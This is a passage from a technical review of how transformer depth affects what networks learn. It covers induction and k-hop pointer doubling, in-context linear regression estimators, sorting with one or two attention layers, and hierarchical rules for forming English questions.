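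This theorem doesn't fully explain why real one-layer models fail. Olsson and colleagues used texts of 512 tokens, a length at which a model of ordinary width easily exceeds the theorem's minimum size. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a model could represent a solution, but training doesn't seem to find one. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task, while two-layer ones could learn it.

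*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a transformer with two layers and one head in each can find earlier occurrences of the last *k* tokens, for any *k*. The first layer packs *k* tokens into one vector by weighting them with powers of three, so different sequences give different vectors, but the numerical precision has to grow with *k*. The paper also shows that a second head in the first layer can replace the third layer of an earlier construction.

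Training may still take a long time to find the two-layer solution. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. A third layer makes more than one solution possible. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows three induction circuits that compete as a three-layer network trains.

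### Following a chain of lookups

In *k*-hop induction, the network repeats the lookup *k* times, starting each repeat from the position the previous lookup found. In `baebcabebdea`, the first hop leads to the `b` at position 7. The previous `b` is at position 4 and a `c` follows it, so the answer after two hops is `c`.

In the string `highfgefdecdbcaba`, a chain of eight hops leads from the final `a`, at position 17, through `b`, `c`, `d`, `e`, `f`, `g` and `h` to `i`. Following the hops one at a time takes eight lookups, but pointer doubling takes only three steps after the first lookup.

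First, two layers give every position a pointer to where its single lookup leads. Each position then repeatedly fetches the pointer stored at the place it points to, which doubles the number of hops covered each time. This is the same method as the pairwise combination used for tracking state.

| Layer | Position 17 fetches from | Pointer found there | Hops now covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
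| 3 | 16 (`b`) | 14 (`c`) | 2 |
| 4 | 14 (`c`) | 10 (`e`) | 4 |
| 5 | 10 (`e`) | 2 (`i`) | 8 |

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that this works for every *k*. A transformer can solve *k*-hop induction with

layers = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. It needs only one head per layer and an embedding width that stays constant as *k* and the input grow. If *k* isn't a power of two, the network keeps a second pointer and advances it by the powers of two that add up to *k*. For 11 hops, these are 1, 2 and 8, so five layers are still enough.

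By the matching lower bound, depth must grow at least in proportion to log *k*. The bound applies when *k* grows as a fixed power of the input length, up to its square root, and width times heads is at most of the order of k^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero. It also relies on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. According to the conjecture, if many computers each hold a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds, they need a number of rounds proportional to log *N* to distinguish one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2.

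Sanford and colleagues connect the two problems by showing that such computers can imitate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. They also write the rings as a string in which every two hops advance one node. With *k* nodes in total, *k* hops lead back to the start if there are two rings, but only halfway round if there is one. A transformer that solved the task with too few layers would therefore let these computers distinguish one ring from two faster than the conjecture allows.

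Doubling depends on all positions updating their pointers at once. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network such as an LSTM, which processes tokens in order, needs either *k* layers or a width at least on the order of *n*/k⁶. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps similarly needs either *k* written steps or a very large size.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) extends the idea to graphs, where a path can branch or reach a dead end. It constructs transformers with three or more layers that look 1 + 2^(layers − 3) steps ahead when choosing a branch, so five layers look five steps ahead and six look nine. It also proves that a two-layer transformer can learn to search graphs when trained on suitably arranged examples, but this proof doesn't cover the deeper networks that use doubling.

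### Which chains trained networks can follow

Sanford and colleagues tested whether training finds the doubling method. They trained transformers with two to six layers on random strings of four letters, with an input length of 100. They trained each network on all values of *k* from 0 to 16 together, with *k* given at the start of the input. The table shows the longest chains that networks of embedding width 128 handled well, next to the longest that the theorem allows.

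| Layers | Longest chain learned | Longest chain in the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 (longest tested) | 31 |

Each added layer doubled the length of chain a network could follow, though most of the networks followed shorter chains than their depth allows. The limits were fairly sharp. The three-layer network's error was below 1 percent for one and two hops but rose quickly after that. The two-layer network got at least 10 percent of answers wrong at every length beyond one hop.

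In this experiment, doubling the number of heads and the width (from 128 to 256) helped about as much as adding one layer, but a three-layer network of width 256 has 2.4 million weights, compared with 0.8 million for a four-layer network of width 128. Sanford and colleagues suspect that width helped because the inputs were short and used only four letters. Even the narrower networks had more values in each vector than there were tokens in the input, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them. The comparison is also limited to two widths, with one reported network of each size and the same learning rate throughout.

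### Whether the layers really double

The attention patterns closely match pointer doubling. In the six-layer network, a first-layer head attended to the previous token. On a 16-hop example, heads in layers 2 to 6 attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, while exact doubling would give 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Sanford and colleagues also measured the overlap between attention and the predicted positions on ten strings, and again found that deeper layers attended further along the chain. They didn't use patching or ablation to check how much the answers depended on these heads.

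When the four-layer network had to follow 16 hops, a head in its second layer still made the first lookup, but no later head clearly matched any position further along the chain. The network got 61 percent of its answers wrong, which is better than random guessing among four letters. Sanford and colleagues suspect that it was inferring likely letters without following the chain. Here too, a network with too few layers seems to have learned a weaker method.

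Training on chains of every length may have made doubling easier to find, since the shorter chains reward the network for computing the intermediate pointers. The networks did almost as well with 3,000 training strings as with an unlimited supply, but with 1,000 they did poorly on most chain lengths. With 1,000 strings, the six-layer network was still much better than the four-layer one at three hops, although three layers are enough in theory. Neither had learned doubling. The six-layer network appeared to make one lookup in each of its last three layers, while the four-layer network had only two layers that made lookups.

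## Linear regression inside a transformer: which estimator each depth learns

Unlike induction, which copies a token already in the prompt, in-context linear regression requires the network to predict a number that may not appear there. The prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by one more x, the query, whose y the network has to predict. Each x is a list of *d* numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them, y = w · x. The coefficients *w* stay the same within a prompt but change from one prompt to the next, and the network is never given them.

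When a prompt has fewer than *d* pairs, many choices of *w* fit it perfectly. Standard statistical methods then give different predictions, so a network's predictions on such prompts show which method it resembles.

### Three estimators

Let X be a table with one x in each row, and let y be the column of known outputs.

Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves *w* in the direction that reduces the squared errors fastest. With step size α, the first step gives w = 2αXᵀy. (This descent happens inside the prompt and is separate from the training that sets the network's own weights.)

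Ridge regression minimizes the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

Ordinary least squares minimizes only the sum of squared errors. If several *w* do this equally well, the convention is to take the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution.

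Suppose the prompt has a single pair, x = (1, 1) and y = 2, and the query is (1, 0). Then Xᵀy = (2, 2).

| Estimator | Coefficients | Prediction for (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step, α = 0.1 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| Least squares, minimum norm | (1, 1) | 1.0 |

The coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 2) also fit the pair exactly, but each has a larger sum of squares than (1, 1). The other two estimators don't fit the pair exactly, because they shrink the coefficients towards zero.

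### Which estimator each size resembles

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers with 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers on this task. They searched over embedding widths ("hidden sizes" in the paper) from 16 to 1,024 and over one to eight heads. Each prompt held 40 pairs, and training lasted 500,000 steps. Every prompt had freshly drawn coefficients, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorizing a finite set of rules.

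To compare a network with an estimator, the researchers gave both the same prompts and averaged the squared difference between their predictions. They also fitted a linear rule to the network's predictions on many queries and compared its coefficients with the estimator's.

The most accurate network had 16 layers, width 512 and four heads. With eight numbers in each x, its predictions differed from those of least squares by less than 0.01 on this measure for almost any number of pairs. With fewer than eight pairs, the network followed the minimum-norm solution, which is also the best possible guess on average because the researchers drew the coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero.

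When they added noise to the outputs, the network's predictions shifted to those of ridge regression. The best-fitting penalty was the value recommended in statistical theory, the noise variance divided by the coefficient variance. A network of any size can therefore resemble ridge regression because of its data.

The comparison of depths used data without noise, where ridge regression has no such advantage. Akyürek and colleagues found three ranges:

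| Layers | Nearest estimator |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

They retuned the width and the number of heads at each depth, so the result doesn't isolate depth.

Varying the embedding width, with depth retuned, produced a similar shift on problems with 16 numbers in each x. Networks came close to ridge-like solutions from a width of about 16 when each x had eight numbers, and about 32 when it had 16. The researchers' construction for ridge regression needs a width that grows with *d*², so training found a solution that needs less width. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparable threshold in 12-layer networks with one head. With 20 numbers in each x, widths of 32 and 64 were enough to imitate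 least squares, but smaller widths were not.

Akyürek and colleagues then probed a trained network for Xᵀy and the least-squares coefficients. Xᵀy became readable around layer 7, and the coefficients around layer 12. A probe with a hidden layer recovered both better than a linear probe did, so the network stored them in a more complicated form than the theoretical constructions use. As a control, the researchers probed networks trained with the same coefficients in every prompt, and recovered Xᵀy much less accurately.

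The order fits an algorithm that first summarizes the pairs and then solves for the coefficients. But gradient descent and ridge regression both use Xᵀy and produce coefficients, so finding these quantities doesn't show which one the network uses. Finding them at layers 7 and 12 also isn't evidence about networks with only two or four layers.

### Ridge regression or an unfinished calculation

The three ranges suggest that networks switch algorithms as they get deeper. They could also all be running the same iterative method and stopping at different points. In the example above, repeated gradient steps approach the least-squares answer:

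| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Newton's method, same start | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

After two steps the prediction is 0.64, almost the same as the 0.67 from ridge regression, though the calculation has no penalty. A network that could run only two steps would look like ridge regression, and one that could run ten would look like least squares.

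The second row shows iterative Newton's method. It repeatedly improves M, an estimate of the inverse of XᵀX, by replacing it with 2M − M(XᵀX)M, and then computes w = MXᵀy. Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 0.6 at each step here, while Newton's method squares the error. One Newton iteration therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of gradient steps taken so far. Pairwise combination and pointer doubling save layers in the same way.

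With a single pair, gradient descent at any stage is identical to ridge regression with some penalty. With more pairs, the two can differ. Suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 along two directions of the coefficients. Two gradient steps with α = 0.1 recover 96 percent of the true coefficient in the first direction and 36 percent in the second. A ridge penalty that also recovers 36 percent in the second direction recovers only 69 percent in the first.

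The estimators that Akyürek and colleagues tried included one step of gradient descent on all the pairs and a single pass through the pairs one at a time, but not two, three or four full steps. Their result for two to four layers therefore shows only that ridge regression was the closest of the estimators they tried, not that the networks computed a penalized solution. Their construction for ridge regression processes one pair at a time and needs at least one layer for each, so a 16-layer network could not run it on 40 pairs.

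### What the trained layers compute

The evidence for gradient descent is strongest for a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes a head's attention weights positive and sum to one. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed weights that make one such layer perform exactly one gradient step. They then trained a layer from random weights, with ten pairs per prompt and ten numbers in each x. Its loss was identical to that of a gradient step with a well-chosen step size, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. After correcting for rescalings that don't change the output, they found that weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones worked equally well. This is much better evidence than matching predictions because it compares the weights themselves.

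Akyürek and colleagues' one-layer networks matched a gradient step poorly, probably because their prompts put each x and its y in separate tokens, whereas von Oswald and colleagues put both in one token. A gradient step has to multiply each x by its own y. With separate tokens, a first-layer head can't do this because, as with induction, an earlier layer must first record which x and y belong together. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that deeper networks given separate tokens first combine each pair and then begin gradient descent.

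Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the best possible single layer of linear attention takes one preconditioned gradient step, meaning a step rescaled differently in each direction. If the inputs have variance λᵢ in direction *i* and there are *n* pairs, the layer divides the average gradient in that direction by

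((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ

With many pairs, the divisor is close to λᵢ, so the step corrects for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. With few pairs, the second term makes the step smaller. For ten pairs and ten directions of variance 1, the divisor is 2.1 instead of 1. A single gradient step can thus shrink the estimate when there are few pairs, much as ridge regression does. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a related proof for a different distribution of inputs. Ahn and colleagues also note a later proof that training reaches this optimum, so here the best algorithm the model can represent is also the one that training finds.

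For deeper networks with L layers, Ahn and colleagues proved that L steps of preconditioned gradient descent form a critical point of training, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A critical point need not be the best solution, but the three-layer networks they trained ended up with weights of the predicted form and a loss close to zero.

Trained networks with several layers usually do better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues traced this to a correction they call GD++, in which each layer updates the input vectors x as well as the predictions. This update shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so the next gradient step can make progress in all directions at once.

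In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues extracted the same update from trained weights. Their networks filled in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression. They removed all but one head per layer and rounded the weights, which left only three numbers that differed from layer to layer. The resulting formula reproduced each layer's internal values with an average squared error below 0.0006. They call the method second-order because it converges about as fast as Newton's method. They object to calling it gradient descent, but the dispute is partly about names, since both groups describe the same arithmetic.

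Lutz and colleagues also reduced the attention width from 20 to 5. The network kept the same update but applied it to a random compression of the data. The number of iterations the extracted method needs is then inversely proportional to the attention width, so a narrower network would need more layers to reach the same accuracy.

Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a standard 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention. They froze the network and trained a new output step for each layer to get a prediction at every depth. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

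Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder for gradient descent. Half of the directions had 100 times the variance of the others, and the directions changed with every prompt. The network still performed like 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, so the network is very unlikely to be using plain gradient descent. It may not be using Newton's method either, because another fast method called BFGS also matched the layers at a steady rate. They claim only that the network uses some second-order method. They compared predictions and didn't extract an update from the weights.

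Some networks may calculate the answer directly instead of repeatedly improving an estimate. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) studies linear attention combined with layer normalization, a rescaling step that can do the division that an exact formula requires. According to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), this solution appears mainly in networks trained with a penalty on weight size, and it doesn't fully explain what they compute.

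A shallow network in Akyürek and colleagues' experiment more likely ran a short iterative calculation than true ridge regression. A direct test would apply the weight-level methods of Lutz and colleagues to networks of two, four and eight layers trained on the same prompts.

### When extra layers help

If layers act as steps of an iterative solver, the depth a network needs should depend on how hard its prompts are for that solver. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) worked this out for linear attention in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*. In their main model, all layers share the same weights, and each layer updates the predictions without changing the x vectors, so an L-layer network takes L gradient steps. They considered three kinds of training data.

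In the simplest, the inputs vary equally in all directions. With very long prompts, one layer is enough, since a single step of the right size lands on the answer. With short prompts, chance makes the sampled inputs uneven, and more steps help. The error that remains is the average of (1 − gλ)²ᴸ, where λ runs over the variances of the prompt's inputs in their different directions and training chooses the step size *g*. For large problems with as many pairs as numbers in each x, this formula works out as follows, relative to always guessing zero:

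| Layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining error | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

(The paper's separate expression for one layer would give 0.25, which doesn't agree with its general formula.)

Akyürek and colleagues compared depths on prompts with few pairs and inputs of this kind, so the theory also predicts a benefit from depth in their experiments. But it predicts that models approach least squares gradually as depth increases, without switching between algorithms. Labeling each depth by the nearest of three estimators would still make this gradual change look like three separate ranges.

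In the second kind of data, the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the pattern is the same in every prompt. Training can store the correction for this pattern in the weights. One layer is again enough for long prompts, but the error rose at every depth when the researchers rotated the pattern at test time.

In the third kind, the directions of high and low variance change from prompt to prompt, so no stored correction works and the network learns general gradient descent. Depth helps here even with unlimited examples. For instance, if the variance is 1 in one direction and 8 in another, one step at the best step size leaves seven-ninths of the coefficient error in both directions, while eight such steps leave 13 percent.

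For this third case, Bordelon and colleagues derived a scaling law with a separate term for each resource:

loss ≈ a·t^(−β/(2+β)) + b·N^(−νβ) + c·L^(−β) + e·P^(−νβ)

Here *t* is training time, *N* is width, *L* is depth and *P* is the number of pairs. Width means the number of input features that reach the network, so it corresponds to the embedding width. The exponent ν describes how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, and β describes how much the less variable directions matter for the answer. Increasing width can't remove the error caused by too little depth, or vice versa. The most efficient use of compute balances the two error terms, which requires depth to grow as N^ν. Doubling the width then calls for twice as many layers if ν is 1 and four times as many if ν is 2.

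A model that uses only total parameter count would miss this. However, the exact exponents apply to a network that can't change its x vectors, so it can't run the faster method that von Oswald and Lutz found in trained networks. Depth also helped in Bordelon and colleagues' experiments with ordinary attention.

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, calculated how many layers the faster method could save. If the input variances across prompts range from 1 to κ, a network that does not change the x vectors needs a number of layers at least proportional to √κ. Without that restriction, the lower bound is proportional to log κ, and a construction based on Newton's method matches it. In their experiments, restricted networks needed more layers to reach a low loss as κ rose from 2 to 4 and then to 8.

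Extra depth can also make a network less reliable. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that a network whose layers each have their own weights can be perfect on its training distribution and still fail badly after a tiny change in the inputs. The worst-case error can grow exponentially with depth. Networks that reuse one layer's weights avoid this if the training data are varied enough. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) finds that training these networks with more repetitions of the layer moves the solution towards general gradient descent. This improves results on unfamiliar inputs even where the error on familiar ones is already zero.

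### Using early results to choose the next step

In all these cases, a deeper network repeats much the same step more times. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) describes a regression task where depth allows a different strategy. The paper compares networks that can collect the same total number of values from the examples. One network collects a single value in each of several layers, and another collects all of its values in one layer.

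When the coefficients came from a normal distribution, the two did equally well. In that case, the values already collected don't affect which one is most useful next. The researchers then arranged the possible coefficients as the leaves of a branching tree. The first value shows which half of the tree contains the correct coefficients, and a deep network can use its next layer to collect a value about that half only. A one-layer network has to select all its values in advance. On the tree task, the deeper network had a lower error than both the one-layer network and the best advance plan the researchers could compute, but a higher error than their step-by-step search.

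They confirmed the strategy by patching an eight-layer network, replacing the settings that control what each layer collects with those from a prompt whose answer lay elsewhere in the tree. The error rose most when the two answers lay on branches that split early and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the answers were close together or the replacement came late. The network therefore used its early results to determine what to collect next, which a single layer can't do.

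## Layers the task does not need: sorting numbers and forming English questions

A transformer needs only one attention layer to sort a list of numbers. In a 2026 study, Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with two to see what they would do with the extra layer. All the networks they analysed sorted lists of the training length almost perfectly, but some used both attention layers and others used only the first. Like the Clock and Pizza networks for modular addition, they gave the same answers by different methods.

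### Two ways to sort

The network receives 16 different whole numbers in random order and writes them out from smallest to largest. At each step it has to find the next number up from the one it just wrote. If the list contains 12 and 30 but no value between them, it has to write 30 after 12, a gap of 18. Each network had one attention head per layer and no information about position.

Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from each trained network, leaving the MLP blocks in place, to find out which layers the network used. In nearly every case, the share of lists sorted correctly either stayed near 100 percent or fell to about zero. Removing the first attention layer made every network fail. They call the networks that still sort without the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage.

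In a single-stage network, the first head attends to the next number and to a few slightly larger ones, about 3.6 numbers in all. The network sometimes gives the right answer even when this head attends most to a wrong number. The head probably picks out a few candidates, and the MLP blocks then choose among them.

In a two-stage network, the two attention layers handle gaps of different sizes. Without the second layer, most of these networks still found the next number when the gap was 1, but not when it was large. The researchers also forced one head at a time to attend to a wrong number and checked whether the network then wrote that number. Once the gap reached about 20, redirecting the second head almost always changed the answer, while redirecting the first almost never did if what the second head received from it was left unchanged.

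At medium gaps, the first head seems to help the second by setting an upper limit on its search. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to a particular number, the second head usually attended to a number between the current one and that limit. In normal use, the second head attended most to the correct number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the first.

### Why longer lists separate the two methods

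When the researchers tested the networks on longer lists, the two-stage networks kept sorting almost perfectly and the single-stage ones failed. The reason appears to be the gaps. For a list of K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap is

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

With numbers up to 256, the average gap between neighboring numbers in the sorted list is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. A list of 256 contains every number, so every gap is 1.

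Single-stage networks have trouble sorting closely packed numbers even in short lists. They can't sort 16 consecutive numbers in random order, but such lists are so rare in training that this hardly affects their measured accuracy. Two-stage networks sort them correctly. On lists eight times as long as those in training, the first head of a single-stage network spread its attention over about 8.7 numbers, compared with 3.1 for the first head of a two-stage network.

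Changing the length of the training lists further supported this explanation. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers, where small gaps are common, sorted consecutive numbers perfectly. Two-stage networks trained on lists of only four numbers no longer handled long lists perfectly. Among these, networks whose first head attended more to the input list when the gap was 1 tended to be more accurate on lists of 256 numbers (a correlation of 0.77).

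The failure on long lists also depends on each layer having only one head. Networks with two heads per layer sorted long lists correctly even when they used only their first layer, and so did one-layer networks with two heads. A single layer with two heads can therefore learn a method that works at every length tested. The paper's title presents one of two sorting algorithms as the only one that works on longer lists, but this is true only of the one-head networks.

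### What decides how many layers a network uses

The table shows how the share of two-stage networks changed with the scale of the starting weights and with the embedding width. The first three rows come from networks that sorted numbers up to 128, with 100 seeds for each setting. The last two come from networks that sorted numbers up to 256, with 70 seeds each.

| Setting | Share of two-stage networks |
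| --- | --- |
| Both layers start at scale 0.01 | 26% |
| Second layer raised to 0.013 | 100% |
| First layer raised to 0.012 | 0% |
| Embedding width 32 | 100% |
| Embedding width 80 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights gets larger updates early on and so develops first. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything useful, the second has little left to learn.

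Width may matter because a wider embedding makes it easier to keep numbers apart, so one attention layer can sort them alone. A larger range of numbers makes this harder, and it made two-stage networks more common. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. In these one-head networks, reducing the width led training to the two-stage method, which uses more depth and copes better with long lists, so smaller networks generalized better than larger ones.

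The researchers also trained 50 networks with four layers. When all layers started at the same scale, every network needed at least its first two attention layers, and some needed all four. Halving the starting scale of the last three layers produced 14 networks that used only the first attention layer. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while all the networks that used two or more layers succeeded. The division of labour by gap size didn't carry over clearly to these deeper networks.

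The extra layer hurt performance on a closely related task, in which the network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed, and outputs the smallest. Single-stage networks did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks tended to fail when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. They did better on some lists with repeated numbers, but not by enough to offset these failures.

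A third task was to make change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 25, 10, 5 and 1 and a sum of 41, the network should write 16, 6, 1 and 0. Reliance on the second layer varied more gradually in this task. Networks that relied on it more tended to do better with larger sets of coins, though the link was weaker than in sorting. Using the spare layer seems to help on long inputs only when it improves performance on the cases that become common as inputs get longer.

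### Two rules for forming a question

Turning an English statement into a question offers a choice between two rules that can be stated in advance. Both move an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front. One rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The other moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, which is correct in English. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, give these examples:

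| Statement | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main verb's auxiliary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The rules differ on the second statement because a relative clause, "who doesn't sing", comes between the subject and the main verb and has its own auxiliary. The first-auxiliary rule uses only the order of the words. Researchers call the main-auxiliary rule hierarchical because it depends on which words belong together.

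The standard training set has 50,000 statements paired with questions, and both rules fit all of them. In another 50,000 examples, the network only has to copy a statement. Some of these statements have a relative clause inside the subject, but the training set never pairs statements of this kind with questions. The test is to turn them into questions. Researchers usually check only the first word of each question, so a network that follows the main-auxiliary rule scores 100 percent and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule scores zero.

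### A best depth in the middle

Early results suggested that transformers learn the wrong rule. Petty and Frank reported a strong preference for rules based on word order in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021). Murty, Sharma and colleagues argued in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) that such studies had stopped training too soon. They kept training for 300,000 steps, long after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had stopped improving. At the best depth, average accuracy on the test questions rose from below 40 percent to nearly 90 percent. They called this structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for a jump in accuracy on new inputs long after a network fits its training examples.

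Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds at each depth, and counted the runs that eventually passed 80 percent. Most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. The same pattern appeared when networks had to change a verb from past to present tense and make it agree with its subject. Later studies using this set-up had six layers for questions and four for verb tense.

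All these networks had an embedding width of 512, so the deeper ones also had more weights, from about 6 million with two layers to 31 million with ten. Neither a shortage of weights nor narrow layers can explain why the deepest networks failed. They might have needed different training settings or more time, since all the networks trained for the same number of steps.

To find a cause inside the networks, Murty and colleagues measured how closely each network's computation could be approximated by a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Of the three depths they compared on each task, the one that generalized best was also the most tree-like. The size of the weights and the concentration of attention did not identify that depth. But even in networks that failed the test, the best-matching trees came close to correct English grammar. So a network can evidently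 compute something like the right tree without using it to choose the auxiliary.

### Depth compared with width

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked whether the same number of extra weights helps more when it adds depth or width. They took T5 models already trained on ordinary web text and trained them further on questions, comparing versions that differed from a standard model in only one dimension. T5 models have one stack of layers for the input (the encoder) and another for the output (the decoder).

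They then rescaled the parameter counts to the same range as the accuracies and fitted straight lines to accuracy against parameter count. The slope was 0.70 when the added parameters came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider MLP blocks and 0.13 when they came from a wider embedding.

Mueller and Linzen also trained smaller models from scratch on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table shows how often each model then put the main verb's auxiliary first. The encoder and decoder each have the listed number of layers. In the last four rows, the MLP width changes along with the embedding width, and in most of them the number of heads changes too.

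| Layers | Embedding width | Parameters | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 512 | 31M | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 512 | 46M | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 512 | 75M | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 512 | 134M | 70% | 48% |
| 8 | 256 | 23M | 62% | 7% |
| 8 | 384 | 50M | 68% | 35% |
| 8 | 768 | 157M | 61% | 45% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 268M | 57% | 26% |

These results favour depth less than the slopes do. With training on Wikipedia, doubling the width from 256 to 512 helped as much as going from two layers to eight. A 4-layer model with 46 million weights and a narrower 8-layer model with 50 million scored the same after training on Wikipedia, though the deeper one was ten points better after training on speech to children. Accuracy fell in the widest models, while going from 8 to 16 layers changed little. The training text mattered at least as much as size. A 2-layer model trained on speech to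 children did as well as a 16-layer model trained on twice as many words of Wikipedia. Each figure comes from one round of training on the text, followed by five rounds of training on questions.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty and colleagues made language models deeper and narrowed their MLPs to keep the parameter count fixed. They built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and trained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models on tasks that test whether a network can combine familiar words and structures in new ways.

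Deeper models generally did better, but adding layers soon stopped helping. On COGS, a task of translating English sentences into logical formulas, accuracy levelled off at four to six layers in all three model families. Two to four layers were enough on a version of COGS with simpler formulas and on a set of questions about US geography.

COGS contains two kinds of test. In the lexical kind, a familiar word appears in a new role, for example "hedgehog" as an object when it was only a subject in training. In the structural kind, the sentence has a new structure, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than in training. Nearly all the benefit of depth was on the lexical tests. Even the deepest models in the largest family consistently failed the structural tests, which are closer to forming questions.

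*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports a smaller experiment with a similar result. The training sentences had prepositional phrases attached only to objects, and adding one or two layers to a two-layer encoder-decoder did not improve its performance on sentences with such a phrase attached to the subject.

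Petty and colleagues also tested models on turning active sentences into passive ones, a task where models can similarly rely on either word order or structure. Deeper models generally did better in the two smaller families. In the largest family, accuracy fluctuated as depth increased, but the deepest models still did better than the shallowest.

Deeper models also predict ordinary text better, which might have explained their advantage. The researchers tested deeper models from earlier in training, when they predicted text only as well as a shallower one did at the end. On COGS, the deeper models still generalized better, up to about six layers. This is good evidence that depth itself helps, but in these experiments it helped mostly on the easier tests.

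### How much the training data decide

Ahuja and colleagues found that what a network is trained to predict can determine which rule it learns. Standard language models are trained to predict every word, here in both the statement and the question. Six-layer networks trained this way chose the main verb's auxiliary about 75 percent of the time, averaged over five seeds. Networks trained only to produce the question, or only to choose its auxiliary, did worse at every depth tested, from 2 to 16 layers. The best of these had 12 layers and averaged 60 percent, with three of its five seeds scoring 100 percent.

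Murty and colleagues attributed the early negative results to short training and unsuitable depths, but the earlier studies had also trained their networks to predict only the output. That choice is probably the better explanation, since Ahuja and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps and tried many depths.

They also found that a network can contain both rules at once. After 15,000 training steps, one network chose the main verb's auxiliary on 30 percent of the test questions. When they removed some of its attention heads and left all other weights unchanged, it chose that auxiliary every time, while removing a different set of heads made it never do so. They could find both sets through most of training, even as the full network moved towards the correct rule. After they added 10,000 examples that fit only the main-auxiliary rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed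 the other rule. Depth may therefore affect which of two competing parts determines the output, as well as which rules a network learns.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the depth at six layers and changed the statements the network had to copy. None of 50 seeds learned the main-auxiliary rule when no statement had a relative clause inside its subject, but most did when every statement had one. The question examples were the same in both cases, so changing the copied statements was enough to change which rule the network learned.

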